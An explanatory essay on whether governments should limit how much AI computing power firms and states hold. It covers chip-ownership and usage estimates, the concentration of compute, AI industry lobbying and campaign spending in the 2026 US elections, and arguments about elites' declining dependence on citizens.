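# Should governments limit how much computing power firms and states can hold?

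## What is computing power, and who holds it?

Computing power for artificial intelligence (AI), or compute, means either the specialised chips used to build and run AI systems or the calculations those chips perform. A few companies, most of them American, own most of the world's supply. Governments already regulate compute for narrower purposes. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to build. Neither law limits how many chips an American or European company may own, and people who study AI policy disagree about whether any law should. Supporters of limits fear that the holder of a very large share of compute could gain political power without winning an election, or could build dangerous systems that nobody else could stop. Opponents argue that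 limits would slow a useful technology, help rival states and give governments a tool they could turn on their critics.

The proposals differ in what they would restrict. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a legal duty begins, such as reporting or testing. A compute cap sets an absolute limit on the compute that anyone may use, own or build, while a share cap limits the fraction of a total that one holder may have. Structural separation would bar one company from owning two layers of the supply chain, such as cloud services and AI models. Enforcing any of these involves measuring compute and identifying who holds it, and both tasks are harder than they seem.

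### Chips, jobs and units

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in a neural network. Nvidia, an American company, designs and sells most of them, and other chips are commonly compared with its H100, released in 2022. Google designs chips called TPUs, Amazon designs Trainium, and the Chinese company Huawei designs Ascend. Large models need many chips, so companies wire thousands together into clusters, inside data centres that supply electricity and cooling. People in the industry often state the size of a collection of chips in megawatts or gigawatts (GW), but electricity is only a rough guide to computing power because the newest chips do several times more work per watt than older ones.

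Training builds a model: the chips adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, over huge quantities of data. Inference runs the finished model, either for users or as agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Developers also spend a great deal of compute on experiments that never become a product. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference on one side and research and training on the other, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, and most public estimates of who holds compute come from it.)

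FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused. FLOP counts the arithmetic operations in a job, and FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip or cluster performs them, so the two relate as distance does to speed. An H100 has a rated peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second (1,979 teraFLOP/s) for 8-bit numbers. Ten thousand H100s running at that rate for 100 days would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though real jobs fall well short of the peak because chips wait for data and for each other. A thousand H100s could in principle do the same job in a thousand days. A rule written in FLOP therefore limits the size of a job, while a rule written in FLOP/s limits how much computing power a firm or state can hold.

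Epoch AI (2026) adds up fleets of different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the peak of Amazon's Trainium2 as 1,299 teraFLOP/s, compared with 1,979 for the H100, so each Trainium2 counts as 0.66 H100e. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held around 700,000 of these chips at the end of 2025, which is about 460,000 H100e and close to the 470,000 that Epoch reports.

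US export rules use another unit, Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by bit length prevents a chip from scoring higher just because it does more operations on shorter numbers. An H100 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, and a Trainium2 has a TPP of 10,392. The Trainium2 is again rated at 0.66 of an H100, so the two units give the same result for these chips. Officials use TPP to decide whether a chip needs an export licence, while H100e is more useful for comparing companies.

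Both units are based on a chip's peak arithmetic speed, though. They ignore how much memory the chip has and how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring chips, which often determine how much useful work it can do. Epoch AI acknowledges that H100e does not perfectly reflect real differences between chips, and a legal limit set in H100e would have the same flaw.

### Why compute is easier to govern than code

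*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can govern compute more easily than data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

Computing power is detectable because a large cluster fills buildings and draws a lot of electricity. OpenAI's data centres had a combined capacity of 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, enough to power roughly 1.5 million average American homes by Epoch AI's estimate. Computing power is excludable because chips are physical objects. A seller can refuse to ship them and a cloud company can shut off a customer, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm from a published paper. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications. Its supply chain is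 also concentrated in a few companies. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of total compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. TSMC depends on the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

All this is much truer of a campus of half a million chips than of a single crate, and smugglers do move chips by the crate. Computing power is quantifiable in the sense that an inspector with access could measure it, but companies rarely publish how much they have, so everyone outside them has to estimate.

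### Who owns the chips

"Holding" compute can mean owning it, renting it or using it. If Google rents some of its TPU chips to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Anthropic decides what runs on them during the contract, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, cannot use them. Google still decides who rents them next and on what terms. Those chips would count towards Google's limit under a cap on ownership, but towards Anthropic's under a cap on use. To write a workable rule, governments would have to decide which kind of holding to limit.

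Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google owned far more than any of the others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that it had the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, and that its own TPUs made up almost 4 million of that.

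No register of chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates who holds them from sales, as its *Methodology* explains. Epoch first estimates how many chips each designer sold, mostly from the designer's reported revenue and the likely price per chip, and then divides those chips among the buyers. Nvidia has said repeatedly that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, without giving a figure for each. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have published estimates of each customer's share, which Epoch adjusts until they fit both Nvidia's statements and the buyers' reported capital spending. For 2025 this gave Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta about 13%, and Amazon and Google about 9% each. Epoch then credits every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon, which is why the five companies' share of all compute is higher than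 their share of Nvidia's sales.

Epoch AI attributes ownership informally, and some data centres belong jointly to a technology company and outside investors, or serve as collateral for loans. Epoch also counts most chips when the vendor books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on.

Epoch AI has also revised its estimates. An earlier release gave the five companies about two-thirds of the world's compute, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that until 15 April, Epoch had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category of "Other" owners, which inflated the world total by around 1 million H100e. If the five companies owned 14.2 million, cutting the total from 21 million to 20 million raises their share from 68% to 71%, about the gap between the two releases. The higher share therefore probably reflects this correction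 more than new purchases. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for its chip-sales data records a correction nearly as large, which cut the number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its own figures.

The 71% figure is probably accurate to within a few points. The upward trend is more certain, because it appears in both the old and the new version, but it may not continue. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia reported that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth, and the five largest buyers' share slipped to a little over half of data-centre revenue.

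### Who uses them

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models, whether it owns its chips or rents them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything: OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic, as of 2025, mainly from Amazon and Google. A ranking by use therefore looks quite different from a ranking by ownership. Epoch AI published these estimates in September 2026 for the end of 2025:

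| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | OpenAI's own disclosure of its power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's whole fleet, times an uncertain share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A power figure from a rival's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's whole fleet, times an uncertain share |
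| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its known data centres |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported, because only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To turn gigawatts into chips, Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, allowing about a quarter of a year for installation. It then estimates how many chips of each type that much power could run, which gives a roughly seventeenfold rise in computing power over two years. Epoch also divided OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion by the going price of an hour on an H100, which gave the equivalent of 1.64 million H100s. The two methods have little in common, yet their results are within 6% of each other. They agree less well for the end of 2024, at 384,000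 and 506,000.

Anthropic's figure starts from a memo by a rival, OpenAI, which told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. Epoch takes about 1,377 megawatts as its central value and multiplies by 865 H100e per megawatt, a rate based on a blend of Trainium2 and more efficient chips, to reach 1.19 million H100e. Tangermann's *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI used the comparison to argue that its growth was "materially ahead and widening". That gave OpenAI a reason to understate Anthropic's power, but spending figures suggest the memo may have overstated it. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's bill, while the memo gave it about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Cheaper chips, or growth that came late in the year, could explain the gap. Project Rainier sets a floor for Anthropic's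 total, since Anthropic appears to be the campus's only large user and rents many other chips elsewhere.

Google's and Meta's total computing power is fairly well known, but it is hard to estimate how much goes to each use. Both companies use a lot of it to run recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos, news or advertisements each user sees. Google also rents chips to outsiders. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the equivalent of 4.98 million Nvidia H100 chips, that about 69% of this capacity was operating, and that DeepMind used 46% of the operating share, or 1.58 million. The 46% could plausibly be anything from a third to two-thirds, and Epoch admits to "significant guesswork". The claim that OpenAI used more compute than DeepMind at the end of 2025 is therefore about as likely to be false as true.

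The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. The share of the world's computing power this represents depends on how many chips were operating. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to install, 16 million were operating, and the five developers used 38% of them. If installation takes two quarters, only 12 million were operating, and the five developers' share would be close to half, although fewer of Google's and Meta's chips would also have been running, which lowers the estimates for those two companies. Epoch's conclusion that the five probably used less than half seems right but isn't certain. Much of the rest was used by smaller developers, recommender systems, and people running open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can run because their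 parameters are published.

Five companies own about 70% of the world's computing power, and five developers use roughly 40%. Only Google and Meta are in both groups.

### Which countries hold it

In August 2026, Dylan Patel, who founded the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, said that about 70% of new AI capacity, measured in watts, was going into the United States and less than 10% into China (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*). He put the American share in 2022 at 45–50% and China's at 30–35%. He attributes the change partly to American export controls and partly to American investors' greater willingness to finance AI companies.

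Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers. Other published shares are higher, mostly because they measure something else. Using Epoch's data, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11% when measured in gigawatts. Chinese owners rely on chips that do less work per watt, so their share of electricity exceeds their share of computation. Epoch AI's figures for May 2025 put 15% of the performance of the world's GPU clusters in China and about three-quarters in the United States, but those figures sort clusters by location, not owner, and American companies also build abroad.

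The 5% figure excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries and smuggled chips, which Epoch added to its data at the end of April 2026, after publishing the figure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. But closing the gap with the American hyperscalers would take millions of chips, and the evidence so far suggests that smuggling has supplied tens or hundreds of thousands. Chinese factories are also unlikely to close the gap soon, since Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

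Hardly anyone else holds a large amount of computing power. Germany, Japan and France used to rank high in scientific supercomputing but now play a marginal part. More than 60 very large AI data centres were operating or under construction in July 2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) places three of them in China and describes the United States as dominant.

### Why holdings concentrate

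Fixed costs are part of the explanation. A developer pays for research and training once, however many people use the model, so a company with a billion users pays far less per user than one with a million. According to Dylan Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, a leading developer has been spending about half its compute on research, a tenth on building the model it will release and 40% on inference.

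But fixed cost explains less than it appears to. Patel also says that the first and largest stage of training Anthropic's Mythos model used under 200 megawatts for about two months, when the company had far more. The leading Chinese developers, apart from ByteDance, have 100 to 200 megawatts in total, and he thinks their models are not that far behind. A developer can evidently build a strong model with a small fraction of OpenAI's computing power. The leaders keep buying more because they want to run more experiments and serve more customers.

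Scarcity matters more, I would not say entirely because chips are rare, but because of how buyers secure them.

Most compute has a customer before it is built, because a cloud company usually needs a tenant's signed commitment to borrow the money for a data centre. Companies that can promise billions of dollars this year therefore get next year's chips. In an earlier 2026 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described how the two leading developers had approached this differently. OpenAI signed enormous contracts early, while Anthropic held back for fear of bankruptcy if its revenue disappointed, and later had to turn to suppliers it would once have rejected.

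Factories cannot quickly relieve the shortage. ASML's machines need mirrors from the German firm Carl Zeiss, and Patel expects output of only about 100 of the most advanced machines a year by 2030, because each supplier waits for firm orders before it expands. A company rich enough to build data centers before it has a customer can profit from the delay. SpaceX built this way, and according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, Google now reportedly pays it $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips, roughly twice the spot price.

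Developers then use the revenue from their compute to buy more. A megawatt of compute typically costs $10–15 million a year, by Patel's figures, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. A developer with that margin can outbid almost anybody whose chips earn less. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple its 2025 spending. This advantage lasts only while customers will pay extra for the leader's model, and competition law might be able to weaken it.

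### How far concentration could go

In an illustration from Epoch AI, two developers together use 20% of the world's compute, and their fleets grow fourfold each year while the world total triples. Their share is therefore multiplied by 4/3 every year and doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3), or about 2.4 years, which Epoch rounds to 2.5. At the end of each of the first five years, their share would be 27%, 36%, 47%, 63% and 84%.

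The leaders' share would pass 100% in the sixth year, so the two growth rates cannot both last. Once the leaders use nearly all the world's computing power, they can add more only as fast as the world makes chips. Epoch calculates that for their computing power to keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion, which would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy.

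The assumed rates rest on little evidence. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, but Epoch says this is too little data to establish a trend. Forecasters have also misjudged the total before. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which started from March 2025, predicted that the world's stock would grow only 2.25-fold a year.

Dylan Patel made a steeper forecast on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026. He expects Anthropic and OpenAI to take about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and 40–50% of that added in 2027, and to control "most of the usable flops in the world" towards the end of 2028. He is counting the compute used for their models, including the machines Amazon uses to run Anthropic's models for its own cloud customers. Hyperscalers and SpaceX would still own much of the hardware, although Anthropic and OpenAI have started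 to acquire their own chips.

On his own numbers, a majority by 2028 looks hard to reach. He expects the world to add 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and roughly 70 GW in 2028. If the two companies took 30% of the new capacity in 2026 and 45% in 2027, they would have about 31 of the first 80 GW. To end up with half of everything added over the three years, they would then need some 44 GW in 2028, or more than 60% of that year's supply. Newer chips do more work per watt, which helps whoever buys latest, but this reduces the required share only a little because most of everyone's compute in 2028 will be new. By contrast, doubling the two developers' share within about three years seems readily achievable on either forecast.

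Patel doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic could reach 100 GW between them by the end of 2028 at anything like today's prices. When his host, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), suggested that total, he answered that they would have to take 70–80% of the year's new compute and might have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt. Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to sell that much at any price. He also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had been withholding their strongest models on safety grounds, and a developer that cannot sell its best model earns less from each megawatt and so has less money to bid for more.

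## Does computing power bring political influence?

A company that owns millions of AI chips might gain influence over governments, most simply by spending its revenue on lobbyists and election campaigns. Governments and electricity companies could also come to depend on its data centres and hesitate to act against it. In the longer run, if AI does most of the work that people are now paid to do, those who control it may have less need for everyone else's consent.

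American politics in 2025 and 2026 offers a partial test. AI companies and their investors spent heavily on elections, data centres became a campaign issue, and voters elected a new Congress in November 2026.

### Lobbying

AI developers lobby more than they used to but still spend less than the older technology companies. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology firm. *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026) gives $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, from the companies' own filings. Those figures add up to $5.79 million, well below the $7.5 million total given by a watchdog group. The companies use different legal definitions of lobbying, so comparisons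 are rough. Issue One (2026), a campaign-finance reform group, counted $41.8 million from 11 technology companies and their trade associations in the first half of the year, 10% more than a year earlier.

These sums are tiny beside what the same companies pay for compute. OpenAI had 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025, and at the prices Dylan Patel gives, its lobbying budget for the quarter would have paid for one of them for five to eight weeks. A company doesn't need many chips to afford lobbyists, and companies with more chips don't reliably spend more on lobbying. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, by Issue One's count, although OpenAI had been using nearly 50% more compute than Anthropic a few months earlier. Meta outspent Google's parent company, which owns far more chips.

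Lobbying spending is also a poor guide to political success. Axios (2025) observed in July 2025 that Nvidia was winning major concessions in Washington while spending less than other technology giants. Nvidia may owe its influence to its position as the main supplier of AI chips, or to its chief executive's friendship with President Trump, but we can't determine which from lobbying totals.

### Campaign money

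Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2025–26 US election cycle. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates they support. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules that would override state AI laws. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter safeguards and has Anthropic's backing, although *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit that received its millions from spending the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million of his own money.

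Estimates of total spending vary. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports at least $54 million from Leading the Future and more than $63 million from Public First, by that group's own count. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites an independent tracker's count of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Part of the gap probably comes from spending outside congressional races, such as the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent on Florida's race for governor. All these totals may be too low because Leading the Future has an affiliated nonprofit that, as Citation Needed points out, does not have to name its donors.

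Leading the Future, which favors lighter regulation, backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, with two races still uncalled. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. Leading the Future's record is weak evidence of influence because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats, nearly all of whom would have won without it. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis of federal records shortly before the vote. The largest share of that 5% was the $4.8 million that two committees linked to Leading the Future spent on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", won despite the state being heavily Republican.

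Winning candidates also did not always do what their backers wanted. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, endorsed state AI regulation that the network's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

### The New York primary

The most expensive fight was over the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Groups that favour AI regulation spent more than $19 million supporting him, including over $13 million from a committee in the Public First network, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. Most of the rest came from two committees,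 one belonging to a cryptocurrency executive and the other funded by AI workers and others concerned about AI safety.

Micah Lasher beat Bores by 39% to 35% in Transformer's nearly complete count. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI camps that he would not take his cues from either.

The effect of the $27 million is unclear. Lasher had the endorsement of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10% chance of winning when Leading the Future entered the race and 31% the day before the vote, but Lasher's chances also rose, from 61% to 68%, as other candidates fell behind. The attacks brought Bores national publicity and more than two dollars of support for every dollar spent against him. Bores lost, but Lasher supports a national moratorium on building data centres.

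The spending may have been aimed mainly at other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that such spending is partly a signal that legislators who push AI regulation without consulting the industry can expect to become targets. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, had spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, and many people credit it with the friendliest Congress that industry has ever had. If the tactic worked for AI, legislators would be afraid to introduce some bills, and election results would not reveal that effect.

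This spending appears not to have worked in 2026. After the primary, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million amid protests from OpenAI's employees. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The legislators who wrote major state AI laws in California and Colorado won House seats with Public First's help.

Political spending may be more likely to block laws than to decide who gets elected. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the president's signature, so an industry with 41 senators on its side can stop most of them. A spokesman for Leading the Future made much the same point after the election. Wins in safe seats therefore look more useful, because senators who would have won anyway can still vote against a bill.

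### Dependence on data centres

Virginia has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, and they use 26% of the state's electricity, compared with 4% nationally (Tran, 2026, *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*). A utility that builds power stations and transmission lines for a new data centre campus has to recover the cost over many years, and if the tenant leaves early, households may have to pay. The largest AI and cloud companies have signed a nonbinding agreement with the White House to cover the full cost of their new power supplies and to sign long-term contracts. Until these commitments are binding, the utility and its regulator have a reason to keep the tenant happy.

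Local governments have less at stake in data centres than the potential tax revenue suggests. A data centre can bring in a lot of tax, but officials often waive much of it to attract the project, and few permanent jobs remain after construction. Some have also kept their negotiations secret. In Hermantown, Minnesota, city, county and utility officials discussed a Microsoft data centre for more than a year before residents found out.

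National dependence worries me more than the local kind, if only because no company has to do anything to exploit it.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, acknowledged that a slowdown in AI investment, which had accounted for about 40% of economic growth in 2025, would risk a recession. A president who believes this will hesitate to impose a rule that might cause a recession. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres, though he may well have done so without fearing a recession. The economy's dependence on AI investment also protects the whole industry more than it empowers any one company. A single owner would gain leverage from it only by accounting for so much of the investment that its decisions alone could significantly affect the economy.

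Data centre builders also depend on the public, because they need land, water, electricity and permits, which residents have become good at denying them. Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many as in the whole of 2025, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). In 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed their entire town council after it approved an Amazon data centre. The governors of Illinois and Maryland once courted the industry with tax breaks but have since proposed suspending them.

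Electricity prices explain much of this. The independent monitor of PJM, which runs the grid in the mid-Atlantic region, attributed $9.3 billion of a year's price increases to demand from data centres, or roughly $340 for each household served. Some analysts partly blame PJM's unreliable forecasts of supply and demand. Either way, governors who rely on the industry for economic growth also need the votes of customers who are angry about their bills.

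But the $130 billion overstates what the largest holders of compute have lost. Schneier and Sanders write in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* that opponents tend to defeat early-stage, speculative projects, many of which nobody would have built anyway. Well-funded projects usually survive. Officials in Saline township, Michigan, which has about 3,000 people, voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued and forced a settlement that let them build it.

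### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. They also gained six governorships, bringing their total to 30. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Dozens of the winning Democrats had campaigned against the technology industry, and several incoming Democratic committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies, data centres and chip exports.

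It is uncertain how much of this was about AI. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. In a survey that Rogelberg reported in June, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters, though it had risen faster than any other. People may also tell an exit pollster that a topic mattered because the pollster has just named it. The ballot measures on data centres are clearer evidence because they covered no other issue, and by Stan's count voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41.

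Opposition comes from both parties. Republican Senator Josh Hawley has described "a concentration of capital, information, and political power without precedent in the American experience", and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren says much the same about the large technology companies. Before the election, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause data centre construction nationwide.

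Still, the new majority has so far made promises but passed no laws. With 56 senators, Democrats would need at least four Republican votes to pass most bills, and President Trump could veto any that passed. Some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special House committee on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. The election showed that AI money could not secure a friendly Congress in 2026, but it is not yet clear whether that money can keep Congress from acting in 2027.

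### Are data centres a distraction?

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argued in July 2026 that opponents of data centres were fighting over the wrong thing. The two accept the complaints about land, electricity prices and pollution, but think the AI companies' wealth and political influence are the greater danger. They argue that the companies can tolerate losing many local fights because they are after the value that whole industries, such as software, design and legal services, now create. American companies are spending about $750 billion on data centres this year, and the market for business software alone is about twice that size. Schneier and Sanders suggest that the companies may even prefer arguing about construction to arguing about how doctors and teachers use their products.

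They also dismiss the contest between the two campaign networks, arguing that the dispute over "safety" is mostly marketing and that OpenAI's backers and Anthropic both profit when people believe AI is powerful enough to need controlling. I doubt this explains the New York primary. Developers that must obey a state safety law face different costs from those that don't, so the two sides had something real to disagree about. But the companies could disagree about safety rules and still share an interest in avoiding higher taxes or a break-up, and neither network campaigned for those.

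The November results are evidence against the claim that data centres distract people. Anger about electricity bills seems to have drawn voters into a wider argument about AI, and candidates who won talked about inequality and the industry's power as well as zoning. Schneier and Sanders themselves call local opposition a starting point. Their warning applies better to what happens after a town defeats a data centre, because the company can usually build elsewhere and the town's victory doesn't change who owns the next one. They would rather tax AI computation, pay for election campaigns with public money and develop AI under public control.

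### How market power and political power feed each other

In 2017 the economist Luigi Zingales described how a company's economic and political power can reinforce each other, a pattern he called the Medici vicious circle after the Florentine banking family. In Akimitsu's (2026) summary of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence*, market power gives a firm both the means and the motive to acquire political power. The firm can spend the profits that competition would otherwise have taken away, and it has reason to do so because those profits often depend on rules a government could change, such as patents, licences or lax merger control. A firm in a competitive market has little to spend, and any favourable rule it won would help its rivals as much as itself, whereas a dominant firm keeps most of the benefit. The dominant firm can then use its influence to secure rules that keep competitors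 out, which raises its profits and lets it spend more on influence.

For this to happen in AI, large holdings of compute must first produce market power. Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud computing scores 1,410 and the use of frontier models about 1,150, the same as markets split equally among roughly seven and nine firms. Scores are much higher further up the supply chain, at 8,100 for advanced packaging, which joins chips to their memory, and 10,000 for the most advanced lithography. Nvidia's share of over 60% of the world's compute would alone contribute at least 3,600 points.

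If Zingales is right, suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment should be better placed than AI developers to start such a circle, and Nvidia's success in Washington fits that. Akimitsu acknowledges, however, that a high score on the index may just mean that efficient firms have won customers. A low score can also hide a firm's power to set prices. Anthropic has at times earned more than three times as much per megawatt of compute as the megawatt costs, which suggests that it can charge well above its costs even with several competitors, although a temporary shortage of compute could produce the same margin.

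The circle also requires political influence to raise profits, and the evidence for that is thinner. Leading the Future wants a federal law that overrides state rules, which would save every developer money, but in November Congress was still arguing about what such a law should contain. OpenAI has lobbied for protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. Sharing warnings about dangerous models may be a good reason for that protection, but leading developers could also use it to compete less. The industry has had more success with the White House, where six large companies signed a voluntary agreement in September 2026 to regulate themselves. The companies have clearly had the means and motive to seek a law that protects their lead, but they have not yet secured one.

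### When rulers no longer need citizens

In *The AI curse*, Stephen Holmes, a law professor at New York University, argues that the powerful accepted democracy because they depended on ordinary people, who could demand rights because they had something to withhold. States needed soldiers and taxes, so they had to give the people who supplied them a say. City governments paid for sewers because disease spread from poor districts to rich ones. Henry Ford raised wages in part because mass production needed customers.

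Holmes argues that AI could weaken this bargain without making everyone unemployed, because it only has to make elites less dependent on everyone else. He compares the result to the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their citizens because oil revenue, rather than taxes, funds the government. A government could tax automated companies to pay everyone a generous income, but Holmes thinks people would still lose political standing because they would not own or govern the source of the money and could not go on strike against it.

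Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine had used the same comparison in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series warning that states and companies would stop investing in people once AI could do their work. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a similar argument, describing how people could lose control without a coup or an AI rebellion. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human participation, and that this need weakens as AI replaces people in each of them. It adds that influence in one area helps to weaken human control in the others.

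The comparison with oil could overstate or understate the danger. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a windfall. But even oil states needed soldiers and police who might refuse orders. If AI could replace those people too, rulers would lose a constraint that every past government has had. This prediction, however, is about systems that can do nearly all human work. Today the US government still gets most of its revenue from taxes on individuals' incomes and wages, companies still need employees, and voters removed a congressional majority in the November elections. Holmes himself says the bargain has not disappeared and perhaps never will in a crude form.

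Holmes disagrees with Schneier and Sanders about data centres. He sees local permission as one of the last kinds of leverage citizens have, because the industry still needs it. He adds that governments could take that leverage away by seizing land, overriding local law or declaring an emergency over the electricity grid.

Limits on concentration would address only part of this problem, because they would spread power among owners but do little for people who own nothing. Suppose a thousand companies each owned a thousandth of the world's chips, and AI did all the work. A ruler would have to bargain with a thousand owners instead of five, and some of them might take the public's side, but workers would still have lost their leverage. Holmes proposes giving the public a claim on the wealth through taxation and democratic control of the infrastructure.

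### Compute or plain wealth?

Most of the campaign money in 2026 came from people who do not hold much compute. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future raised $25 million in the first quarter, all from venture capital. Fairshake spent $166 million, more than the two AI networks combined, on behalf of an industry that does not need AI chips. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, nearly four times as much as the AI networks. His AI company used the least compute of the five leading developers at the end of 2025, and he had been the world's richest person before he founded it.

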